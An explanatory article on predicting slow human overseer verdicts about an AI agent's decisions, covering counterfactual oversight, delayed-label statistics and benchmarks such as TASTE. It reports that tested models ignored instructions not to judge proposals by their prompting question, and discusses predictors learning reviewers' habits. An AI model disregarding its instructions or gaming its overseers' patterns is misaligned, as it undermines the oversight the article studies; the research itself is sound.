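# Learning to predict overseer judgments when the labels arrive days or months late

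## Late reviews and the models that predict them

Machine learning models usually learn from examples labelled with the answer that someone regards as correct. For many judgments about what an AI system did, the correct answer is whatever a person, panel or institution, called the *overseer*, concludes after careful review, and that conclusion may come weeks or months after the system acted. A *verdict* is the overseer's final judgment on one decision, either an approval or an objection. An *oversight predictor* is a model that learns from past verdicts to forecast new ones, and its forecast for a decision still awaiting a verdict is a *provisional prediction*.

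Predicting an overseer's verdicts is in most respects ordinary supervised learning. It is difficult because most decisions never get a verdict, and the verdicts that arrive today are for decisions made weeks or months ago.

### Why verdicts come late

Some of the delay is time the overseer spends thinking. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owain Evans calls a judgment slow when it takes a long time because the judge reasons through many steps, runs experiments or consults experts. His standard example takes five days. The model's task is to predict what this person would conclude, which may differ from the truth. Evans gives two reasons for choosing this target. The judgments we ultimately want to predict depend on preferences, which are not objectively true or false, and even on factual questions the available labels are expert opinions, some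 of which are wrong. A model that predicted the overseer perfectly would therefore reproduce the overseer's mistakes too.

Procedure can delay an institution's reviews. Appeals Centre Europe is a private body, certified under the European Union's Digital Services Act, that reviews disputed decisions by social media platforms. Its staff check whether a dispute falls within their remit, ask the platform for the material, wait up to 30 days for it, and then judge whether the platform followed its own rules. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026 and ranged from two weeks to three months. The law gives such bodies 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator's guidance, CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

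A larger panel can take longer still. The Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took its first case about a permanent account ban in January 2026. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) shows two weeks of public comment and a decision published on June 4, 135 days after the Board selected the case. Meta had imposed the ban in 2025, so at least 155 days passed between the ban and the verdict. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, which announced the verdict, mentions more than 750 public comments. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* reports that under the Board's 2023 rules, an expedited case takes between 48 hours and 30 days, but the Board then leaves out public comments, so part of the usual delay comes from the consideration that makes the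 verdict valuable.

Other verdicts have to wait for events. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and Ribeiro de Faria, 2026) lists several examples, including fraud that a bank confirms only after a dispute resolves and loans that default months after approval. A panel judging whether an AI agent was right to restore an account may likewise want to see what the account holder does next.

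Automated systems can make decisions much faster than people can review them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that EU users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems over two years, or roughly 226,000 a day. In one year, Appeals Centre Europe issued just under 3,000 decisions in cases where it had seen the disputed content, or about eight a day. Even with unlimited reviewers, the wait would be a problem. A system that handled 1,000 accounts a day and held each one for 65 days would keep 65,000 account holders waiting at any moment.

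### The human in the counterfactual loop

*Human in counterfactual loop*, an Arbital essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, proposes a way to let slow human judgment govern fast decisions. People who discuss the supervision of autonomous systems commonly distinguish systems that run unsupervised, systems that do what a human tells them (a human *in* the loop) and systems that a human watches and may override (a human *on* the loop). Christiano added a fourth arrangement, in which the system does what it predicts a human would have told it to do if asked.

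1. The system reaches a point where it needs human feedback on something it might do.
2. It flips a biased coin that seldom comes up heads. Christiano suggests a chance of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
3. On heads, the system sends a human the relevant context and asks for a judgment, which may come long after the decision. On tails, it consults nobody.
4. Whichever way the coin lands, a predictor forecasts the feedback that the human would eventually give after heads. The system uses this forecast as if a human had just supplied it.
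5. When a real answer arrives, it becomes training data for the predictor.

The arrangement is counterfactual because nearly every forecast concerns a consultation that never takes place. As long as the predictor cannot foresee the coin, it only has to make an ordinary conditional forecast of what the human will say if the coin lands heads. When a consultation does take place, the system has already acted on the forecast, so the human's answer cannot change that decision. The answer provides training data for the predictor and a definite outcome for it to forecast.

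Since nobody waits for the answer, the overseer can be slow and can be many people. Christiano even suggests a "democracy-in-the-loop", though he acknowledges practical problems with it. He gives two reasons to keep the chance of heads above zero. The first is that reviewers who never review anything forget how to do it, though one person could stay in practice on a few cases a day or a month while overseeing thousands of machines. The second is that the predictor needs data. A capable predictor might need very little, because it can draw on other evidence about what people want. For example, someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect an objection to any plan that involves dropping them. For a weak predictor, regular consultation may be the only way to learn.

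Christiano acknowledges that the approach depends mainly on the quality of the predictor. Prediction gets harder as the domain gets more complex, and there is no guarantee that the predictor will be good enough for the system it is meant to oversee. A weak predictor will let through errors that a human reviewer would have caught.

The scheme is close to a familiar practice. In a companion essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano restates it as labelling a random subset of live cases and training on them continuously, which formally guarantees that the training cases resemble the rest. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes it in much the same way and makes explicit that the prediction must not influence the label.

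### A running example

Suppose an AI agent decides 1,000 times a day whether to restore a suspended social media account, and acts on each decision immediately. Ten of each day's decisions, chosen at random, go to a human panel. The panel eventually objects to 20% of the decisions it sees and approves the rest. Approvals take 10 days on average and objections take 60, perhaps because a panel inclined to overrule the agent asks for more evidence and has to write out its reasons.

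Both waiting times follow an exponential distribution. If the mean is *m* days, the chance that the verdict has come within *s* days of the decision is 1 − e^(−*s*/*m*). After 30 days the panel has therefore delivered 95% of the approvals it will give on a day's cases, but only 39% of the objections. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so an objection that still hasn't arrived after 60 days will take another 60 on average.

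The mean delay over all reviewed cases is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 days. With 10 new cases a day, about 200 are waiting at any moment once the scheme has run for some months. The panel takes on 3,650 cases a year, and about 730 of them will end in an objection. That is little data for training a model, even though the example assumes a generous review rate of 1% of decisions. At Christiano's rate of one in 100,000, the panel would see one case every 100 days.

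The numbers are invented but not wildly different from real ones. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35% of the account suspensions whose content it could examine, in a sample of fewer than 150. That sample includes only people who chose to complain, so it is weak evidence of how often platforms err across all suspensions. The exponential shape is convenient, but it leaves 22% of objections unfinished after 90 days and 5% after 180, the two limits in EU law. A real body with a deadline would have a shorter tail.

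### What is visible, and when

The *delay* is the time between a decision and its verdict. Research on data streams, the branch of machine learning concerned with data that arrive continuously, calls it verification latency. A *pending case* is a decision that has gone to review and has no verdict yet. Pending cases still carry some information. If the panel received a case 40 days ago and has not answered, its delay is known to exceed 40 days, while its eventual length and the content of the verdict remain unknown. Statisticians call this partial knowledge *censoring*. (Prati and Ribeiro de Faria also apply the word to labels that a model's own decisions withhold, which is a matter of selection and not of waiting.)

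A *never-reviewed case* is a decision that nobody sends to the overseer. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) treats this as the extreme of lateness, where the label is "infinitely delayed". In the running example, the never-reviewed cases are those left out of a *random audit*, in which chance alone determines what the panel sees. Under *selective review*, the chance of being picked depends on the case or on the model's own output, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted.

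Prati and Ribeiro de Faria combine lateness and selection in one expression, the observation mask. Let *s*ₖ be the day of decision *k*, Δₖ its delay, and *A*ₖ a number that is 1 if somebody selects the case for review and 0 if nobody does. With the notation slightly adapted, the mask on day *t* is

*O*ₖ(*t*) = *A*ₖ × 1[*s*ₖ + Δₖ ≤ *t*],

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A training algorithm can use the label only when the mask is 1. If the agent decides a case on day 100, the draw selects it and the panel takes 45 days, the mask is 0 up to day 144 and 1 from day 145. If the draw passes the case over, the mask stays at 0 forever. Of the 1,000 decisions on any one day of the example, an average of 8.4 have a visible verdict 30 days later and 1.6 are pending. The other 990 will never have one.

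The mask is 0 for both pending and never-reviewed cases, and whether a developer can tell them apart depends on who selects cases for review. An operator who selects the cases knows *A*ₖ from the start, but when outsiders select them, the developer may not learn *A*ₖ until a label arrives. For example, Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes over accounts suspended in the previous six months, so during that time a platform cannot know whether a user who hasn't complained has accepted the suspension or will dispute it later.

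Real records also contain outcomes that are not judgments of the content. Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default when a platform fails to supply the disputed content, and 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026 were defaults. Counting these as objections would put the objection rate at 88%, compared with 59% among cases in which reviewers saw the content. A model trained on all the decisions would mostly learn to predict which content platforms fail to supply.

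Switching the two parts of the mask on and off gives the four settings into which Gomes and colleagues sort the field. Labels are immediate if every Δₖ is negligible and delayed otherwise; the data are fully labelled if every *A*ₖ is 1 and partly labelled otherwise. Applied to one day of the agent's work, they look like this:

| | The panel reviews every decision | The panel reviews 10 decisions |
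|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts come at once** | Immediate, fully labelled: 1,000 verdicts the same day | Immediate, partly labelled: 10 verdicts the same day, 990 never |
| **Verdicts come late** | Delayed, fully labelled: 1,000 verdicts over the following months | Delayed, partly labelled: 10 verdicts over the following months, 990 never |

Oversight by a slow panel belongs in the bottom right corner, where the literature is thinnest. Gomes and colleagues found that most work on learning from partly labelled streams assumed immediate labels. Four years later, *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) still ranked late labels as the least addressed of the six data stream problems it listed. Active learning, which requests labels for the most informative cases, helps only partly. Gomes and colleagues point out that a human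 expert may answer too slowly, and the chosen cases may be out of date by then.

An oversight predictor for this setting should give *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the cases to which it assigns a 20% chance of objection should eventually draw one. Calibration matters more than usual when labels are late, because the predicted probability may have to stand in for the missing verdict for months. Calibration is not enough by itself, since a model that assigned 20% to every account in the example would be perfectly calibrated but could not identify which decisions were more likely to draw an objection.

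The agent's operator has 200 cases pending and 990 more each day that no reviewer will see, which raises three questions. The first is how to train a predictor on the verdicts received so far, when objections arrive much later than approvals. The second is how the predictor can stay accurate under *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases or standards behind the training labels and those the predictor now faces. This is hard if users or the panel change while the verdicts that would reveal the change are still pending. The third is when, if ever, the agent should act on a provisional prediction instead of waiting for the panel.

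## How well considered human judgments can be predicted

All three questions presuppose that a model can predict the panel's verdicts reasonably well. Few experiments have tested this for judgments that take people longer than a few seconds. The largest early attempt, in 2018, failed for well-documented reasons. Models have improved greatly since then, but in the closest recent test, the best model did only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two research proposals an expert preferred.

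### Quick judgments, considered judgments and the truth

In the running example, a reviewer who glances at a suspended account's posts for 20 seconds might see nothing wrong and approve the agent's decision to restore it. Given an afternoon, the same reviewer might notice that the account posts in step with a dozen others, and object. An oversight predictor has to forecast the judgment the reviewer would reach after that afternoon's work, even though the reviewer could still be mistaken about whether the account belongs to a coordinated campaign.

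In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) call a judgment fast if most people can make it easily in roughly 30 seconds or less. The distinction between fast and slow judgments depends on how long people take and whether they use outside information, so quick arithmetic still counts as fast.

Fast and slow judgments are often the same. A student can tell in seconds that a video lecture is inaudible. But a lecture that looks useful at first may turn out to be full of errors once someone tracks down the sources. A recommender trained on clicks and likes learns mostly from fast judgments and will keep recommending that lecture. An oversight predictor would have the same defect if it were trained on reviewers' first impressions because they were easier to collect.

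### How disagreement limits accuracy

Competent overseers often reach different conclusions about the same case, so no predictor can match all of them. Suppose each case goes to whichever panel is free, and let *p* be the chance that a panel assigned this way objects to a particular decision. If a predictor has the exact value of *p* but no information about which panel will sit, it does best by predicting the more likely verdict, which is correct with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). For example, if 30% of panels would object, the best possible prediction is right 70% of the time.

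Nobody observes *p* directly, but a developer can measure how often two panels agree when they review the same case independently. For a single case this happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Let *A* be the average agreement rate over all cases. Some algebra then gives limits on any predictor that doesn't know who will judge:

- Its best possible accuracy lies between *A* and ½(1 + √(2*A* − 1)).
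- Its lowest possible average squared error is (1 − *A*)/2, because two panels disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and the unavoidable squared error on a case is *p*(1 − *p*).

If two experts agree on 77% of cases, for example, a model's highest possible accuracy is between 77% and 87%, and its squared error cannot fall below 0.115. The maximum accuracy is 77% if panels are unanimous on 54% of cases and evenly split on the rest, and 87% if every case divides them 87 to 13. Human agreement is therefore not a strict limit on a model, since one that always predicted the majority view could match a randomly chosen expert more often than a second expert would.

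The formulas assume that panels are interchangeable and judge independently. A predictor that knows who will be on the panel can exceed the ceiling by learning how individual members tend to judge. Agreement rates also need to be compared with chance. In the running example, where the panel objects to 20% of decisions, two panels that each objected to a random 20% would agree 68% of the time.

Disagreement between panels limits a forecast's accuracy but does not prevent calibration. If 30% of panels would object to a decision, the right forecast is 30%, whatever the panel that reviews it decides. To measure disagreement, an operator has to send some cases to two panels that do not confer. A hundred such double reviews would measure an agreement rate near 77% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The second reviews would use ten days of the example's review capacity.

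### The 2018 study of slow judgments

Slow labels are expensive. If finding the errors in a lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, nobody will pay for millions of such evaluations. Evans and colleagues, at Oxford and the research organisation Ought, proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and training a model on both. A person's fast judgment is an *early signal*, something observed soon after a decision that helps predict the later verdict. Such a signal can replace the verdict only under certain conditions.

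No existing dataset recorded fast and slow judgments by the same person on the same question, so the team built one around two tasks. In the first, called Fermi comparisons, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another without looking anything up. Some questions were simple, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others required several steps, such as multiplying the population of Moscow by the angle between the hands of a clock at 1:45. In the second task, people judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The statements came from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, whose experts' especially slow judgments served as the correct answers.

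Participants estimated the probability that each statement was true three times. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for the fast judgment, another 60 to revise it and a further 180 to reach the slow judgment. For political statements, these periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could finish early, so some "slow" judgments took half a minute. The participants were mostly volunteers recruited through social media who wanted to improve their probabilistic judgment. In a pilot with paid online workers, the team had struggled to find incentives that discouraged both looking up answers and entering 50% every time.

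The team collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 on 1,769 political statements. The task was to predict a particular person's slow judgment on a particular question. Predictions were scored by the squared difference between the predicted and actual probability. To simulate a scarcity of slow judgments, the team masked many of them in the training data. The heaviest masking removed both the medium and slow judgments for 90% of person-question pairs and only the slow judgment for another 7%, leaving 3% of the slow judgments.

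Two simple methods gave the best results. A hierarchical Bayesian regression pooled everyone's judgments on a question and extrapolated from them, without using the judges' identities or the question's text. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique in film recommendation, used patterns of similar answers across people and questions. The table compares their squared errors with three reference points. "Truth" predicts that everyone gives the correct answer with full confidence, while "typical answer given the truth" predicts the average response to true statements or to false statements, whichever applies.

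| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 97% removed | Political, all slow labels | Political, 97% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Typical answer given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Truth | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

These gains are small. On the Fermi questions, an error of 0.098 means the predictions typically missed by 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always answering 50%. On the political statements, the best trained model barely improved on that baseline. Encouragingly, the masking did little harm. With 97% of the slow labels removed, SVD kept about two thirds of the best model's improvement over the baseline on the Fermi task.

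The bottom row is the clearest evidence that predicting a judge's answer is a different task from finding the right one. A model that had every correct answer, and predicted that people would be fully confident in it, did far worse than one that always predicted 50%. This is because people are seldom certain. If someone puts 70% on a true statement, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 50% has an error of only 0.04. Having the correct answers did help once the model converted them into the probabilities people typically give. On the political statements, this gave a lower error than any of the trained models.

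Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and they gave a detailed diagnosis:

- Fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow ones were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. They recommended tasks that need more thinking and research, in which each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly.
- Differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise. The median participant answered only five questions per task, and the data could not rule out that the best two thirds of participants were equally skilled. Methods that rely on similarities between people therefore had little to learn from.
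- The algorithms could not exploit the content of the questions. There were fewer than 2,500 per task, and guessing whether a question will be hard for people requires language skills and world knowledge that the models of 2018 lacked.

The last problem matters most for oversight. The team pointed out that a model that predicts slow judgments only from other people's judgments cannot generalise to questions that no human has yet answered, and 990 of the agent's 1,000 daily decisions are such questions. Language models can now read a case and reason about it, which solves much of this problem but doesn't help when judgments are too hasty or too noisy to learn from.

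### Predicting researchers' preferences

The closest modern counterpart is a study of AI safety research proposals, where judgments usually can't be checked against a known answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They had an AI model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

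Before discussion, researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals for a question 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. If the researchers were interchangeable, the formula above would put the highest accuracy any predictor of those judgments could reach between 53% and 62%. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgments made with strong confidence. Agreement was only 59% among confident judgments before discussion and 49% among all judgments afterwards, so Baig and colleagues have no evidence that discussion helps when people remain unsure. Because they compared researchers who had not talked to each other, the higher agreement cannot come from partners adopting each other's views.

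For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident post-discussion judgments in which the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers in the opposite discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. It did 77% of the time. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were randomly dropped to meet the limit. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

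Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly distinguishable from guessing, since the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points either way. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues caution that it is difficult to rank the models with so few pairs.

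Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to judge a proposal by how well it answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on the question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different ones. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the other 74 pairs. It also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so part of its deficit may come from how people use it.

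The filtering makes TASTE a better measure but less representative, because its 92 pairs are those on which a confident expert saw a large difference. A panel that oversees an agent must also judge cases that leave experts unsure. A predictor would probably be less accurate on those cases, for the same reason that experts agreed less on them.

### Other labels for good judgment

Several projects published in 2025 and 2026 measure what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. They use very different labels, and their results depend heavily on which label they use.

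*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research by its results. The model under test designs experiments on a machine learning problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the label is how well the final product performs on test data. The baseline for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt by at least two human experts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

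A model can therefore outperform experts at choosing experiments, while models of about the same generation struggle to predict which proposals experts will like. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast feedback and easily checked results. But the skills also differ. In the 2018 study, knowing the right answers led to bad predictions of people's judgments. Rising scores on outcome benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can stand in for an overseer.

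*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) uses two labels. Six models each read recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold the model had set in advance, and ranked them. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments. The first label is whether the result passed the threshold. The models' forecasts beat a base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model forecast about as well after seeing only the original paper and the proposals. The second label is how valuable three AI auditors rated each experiment. The models' favourites matched the auditors' more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than always picking the experiment the model had written first.

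Even a clear-cut label, such as whether a result passed a threshold, can differ from a considered reading of the evidence. Four of the attempts tested the same idea, and all three AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three of the attempts had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Agreement with AI auditors is also weak evidence of agreement with human auditors unless someone has checked the AI auditors against people.

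Citations are the slowest label in this group. Over months or years, a research community delivers a sort of collective verdict on a paper by citing it or ignoring it. Millions of these verdicts already exist, and they are free to use. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which describes a benchmark called TastyBench, uses citation velocity, the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's citations over time. Baig and colleagues list *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, by Tong and colleagues (2026), as another work that measures taste through citations. The TastyBench paper describes citation velocity as flawed. People cite papers for many reasons, including fashion and convenience, and most of those who cite a paper never set out to evaluate it. The equivalent for the account-restoring agent would be to count user complaints about each restored account, which measures attention as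 well as error.

In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from a 2025 snapshot of the literature. *IdeaTaste* scores the proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

| Source | What the model does | Label | When the label arrives |
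|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Picks the better of two proposals | One expert's scores after discussion | After minutes of reading and talk |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designs experiments on a set problem | Test score of the final product | Within five days |
| Kanke | Forecasts and ranks its own experiments | Threshold passed or not; ratings by AI auditors | After a run of at most 45 minutes and an audit |
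| *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* | Judges papers from descriptions of them | Speed at which citations accumulate | After months or years |
| Zhong and colleagues | Writes research proposals | Similarity to later publications | The following year |

Only TASTE asks a model to predict the considered opinion of a human expert, which is what an oversight predictor must do.

### Are these judgments slow enough?

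Even TASTE arguably doesn't measure slow judgment. Baig and colleagues allowed 90 minutes to score five groups of three proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. The 2018 study allowed at most a little over four minutes for a Fermi question and eight for a political statement. These times are all far shorter than the five hours of fact-checking that Evans and colleagues imagined for a single lecture.

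The objection is sound, but it does not settle whether longer deliberation would make verdicts easier or harder to predict. The TASTE discussions give some indication. Baig and colleagues transcribed them and used an AI model to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, in 9% somebody did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both researchers found the text confusing. More time would presumably resolve many of these cases, which make up about a third of the total. Days of thought might not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

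Longer reviews also bring in facts that aren't available to the predictor. If the panel writes to the account holder and receives a convincing explanation, its verdict depends on a letter that did not exist when the agent acted. More deliberation can therefore make the verdict less noisy but also harder to predict from the original case file. We can't tell from either study which effect is larger. Part of a 60-day review is procedural delay, but even a few hours of deliberation per case would be more than in any of these experiments.

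### Learning the judge or learning the reasoning

A predictor may also be accurate for the wrong reason. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) predicted the outcomes of US asylum cases with about 80% accuracy when the cases opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. The applicants had not yet testified, so the model could not have based its predictions on their testimony.

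An applicant's nationality is partly legitimate evidence, since the risk of persecution differs between countries, but the judge's identity is not evidence about the applicant. If the operator wants only to anticipate verdicts, the model still did its job, because an accurate prediction has to reflect the judges' habits if they decided largely by habit. That does not justify using the predictions in place of review, because review is valuable for the attention it gives to the particular case.

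TASTE shows hints of the same shortcut. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier preferences, the models' justifications often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to favour. The examples improved accuracy for some models but not others, and the team left them out of the standard test. The labels encourage this shortcut because one of the ten researchers supplied about 40% of them. The 2018 data, by contrast, had only about five questions per person, too few for the algorithms to learn individuals' habits, and the algorithms lacked the language ability to learn from the content of the questions.

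A predictor that relies on reviewers' habits can be very accurate on past cases but fail when the panel's membership changes or the agent starts making a new kind of mistake, so overall accuracy won't reveal the problem in advance. An operator can test for it by withholding reviewers' names from the predictor and by measuring its accuracy on verdicts from reviewers absent from the training data. A more direct test uses pairs of cases that differ in a single fact the panel would consider decisive, such as whether the account holder had already received a warning. A predictor that has learned the panel's reasoning should change its forecast when that fact changes.

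## Verdicts that have not arrived yet

Whenever the operator trains an oversight predictor, about 200 cases are still waiting for a verdict. The easiest ways to handle them are to count them as approvals or leave them out. Both make the panel look more lenient than it is, because its objections take six times as long as its approvals.

Online advertisers have worked on a closely related problem for more than a decade. A shopper who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product three weeks later, so a model that predicts purchases has to learn from clicks whose outcome is not yet known. The industry calls the purchase, or any other action an advertiser pays for, a *conversion*. A conversion corresponds to an objection in the running example, since both are the less common outcome and can arrive late.

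### What silence means

Under *objections-only reporting*, a panel reports only its objections, and the operator treats silence as approval. Advertising works the same way, since shoppers don't announce that they have decided not to buy. Under *full reporting*, the panel also reports its approvals, and the simplest approach is to train only on finished cases.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 reviewed cases, all 30 days old, the panel will eventually object to 200. So far it has sent 79 objections and 760 approvals, which leaves 161 pending. Of those, 121 will end in an objection and 40 in an approval.

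Under objections-only reporting, the operator sees 79 objections and 921 silent cases. The objection rate looks like 7.9% instead of 20%, and a silent case still has a 13% chance of an objection (121 out of 921). Under full reporting, the operator sees 839 finished cases, and 9.4% of them ended in an objection. A pending case has a 75% chance of ending in one (121 out of 161). The same calculation for other ages gives:

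| Age of the cases | Objections-only: apparent objection rate | Objections-only: chance that a silent case draws an objection | Full reporting: objection rate among finished cases | Full reporting: chance that a pending case draws an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 3.1% | 17% | 5.7% | 37% |
| 30 days | 7.9% | 13% | 9.4% | 75% |
| 60 days | 12.6% | 8% | 13.7% | 97% |
| 120 days | 17.3% | 3% | 17.8% | over 99% |
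| 180 days | 19.0% | 1% | 19.2% | over 99% |

When overseers report only their objections, a long silence is reassuring, because most silent cases are approvals that nobody will ever announce. But if overseers report approvals too, nearly all of those arrive within a month, so a longer silence is a warning sign. Advertising methods assume that silence is reassuring, and an operator who used one unchanged where all verdicts are reported would treat the most worrying cases as the safest.

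Adding older data reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the operator trains on all reviews from the past year, the objection rate still appears to be 16.7% under objections-only reporting and 17.7% under full reporting. Scaling every prediction up by the same factor doesn't fix this if some objections take longer than others. Suppose the panel objects to 20% of each of two kinds of account, but takes an average of 20 days to object to the first kind and 120 days to object to the second. After 30 days of objections-only reporting, the apparent rates are 15.5% and 4.4%. A model trained on these labels would rate the first kind as more than three times as risky as the second, even though they are equally risky.

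Under full reporting, delay causes bias only if it depends on the verdict. If approvals and objections took equally long, the finished cases would be a random sample of all cases. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, treats this as a special case of a general theory of learning from late labels. The theory measures how much information the labels received so far provide, as a share of what complete labels would provide. In the example at day 30, if the cases' features are ignored, this share is 28% under objections-only reporting and 82% under full reporting. An operator who persuades the panel to announce its approvals therefore nearly triples the information in month-old cases before using any statistical correction. The calculation assumes that the operator knows how long each kind of verdict takes. Gaikwad leaves open how well anyone can estimate this from incomplete data.

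### A likelihood for late objections

The standard model for learning when overseers report only objections comes from Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), which dealt with purchases made up to a month after the advertisement. The paper combines one model that predicts whether a purchase will happen with another that predicts the delay. Together they determine how strongly a given period without a purchase counts as evidence that none will follow.

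In the terms of the running example, let *p* be the chance that the panel will eventually object to a case. If it does, assume the delay is exponential with rate *r* per day, so the mean delay is 1/*r*. The operator can observe one of two things:

- **An objection after *d* days.** The panel had to be going to object, which has probability *p*, and the objection had to take *d* days, which has probability density *r* exp(−*rd*). The case contributes *p* *r* exp(−*rd*) to the likelihood.
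- **Silence for *e* days.** Either the panel will never object, which has probability 1 − *p*, or it will object but has not done so yet, which has probability *p* exp(−*re*). The case contributes 1 − *p* + *p* exp(−*re*).

Training finds the *p* and *r* that make the whole record most probable by maximising the sum of the logarithms of these contributions. Both *p* and *r* can depend on the features of the case. *Display advertising* (2017), by Safari and colleagues, calls the result a mixture model, because the cases with no conversion so far include some that will convert later and some that never will.

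One way to fit the model, called expectation–maximisation, also shows how it treats silence. Given the current estimates, the chance that a silent case will still draw an objection is

*p* exp(−*re*) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(−*re*)).

With *p* = 0.2, a mean delay of 60 days and 30 days of silence, this is the 13% from the table. The algorithm counts the case as 13% of an objection and 87% of an approval, re-estimates *p* and *r*, and repeats until the estimates converge. A case that arrived this morning counts as 20% of an objection, so its silence has no effect on the estimate. A case that has been silent for a year counts almost entirely as an approval.

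Full reporting needs one more parameter, the rate *s* at which approvals arrive. An approval after *d* days contributes (1 − *p*) *s* exp(−*sd*), and a case pending for *e* days contributes *p* exp(−*re*) + (1 − *p*) exp(−*se*). If *r* and *s* are equal, the expression for pending cases simplifies to exp(−*re*), which does not depend on *p*. Pending cases then carry no information about the objection rate, so the operator can leave them out.

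### Few objections or slow ones?

The model can correct for lateness only if it can estimate the delay. *TWICE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation in which the rate seen in a short window equals the eventual rate multiplied by the share of outcomes that have arrived. A low observed rate may therefore mean that objections are rare or that they are slow. Soon after the decision, the expected share of cases with an objection is approximately *p* × *r* × *e*, so the data are enough to estimate the product of *p* and *r* but not either one separately.

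Suppose the operator has followed cases for only 30 days. About 8% of cases will have drawn an objection by then if the objection rate is 12% and the mean delay is 30 days, if they are 20% and 60 days, or if they are 36% and 120 days. The operator can distinguish these combinations only by when the objections arrived within the month. Of the objections that arrive by day 30, 56% would come in the first 15 days if the mean delay is 60 days and 53% if it is 120. Distinguishing these two delays at two standard errors takes roughly 770 objections, nearly three years of reviews in the example.

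Even that assumes the operator knows the delay is exponential. Without an assumption about its shape, no number of 30-day records can determine the eventual objection rate, because any rate above the 7.9% seen so far is compatible with some pattern of later objections. With full reporting, the operator also knows that 16.1% of cases are still pending at day 30, so the eventual rate must be between 7.9% and 24%, whatever the delays look like. By day 60, the range narrows to between 12.6% and 20.2%. Under objections-only reporting, the upper limit stays at 100%.

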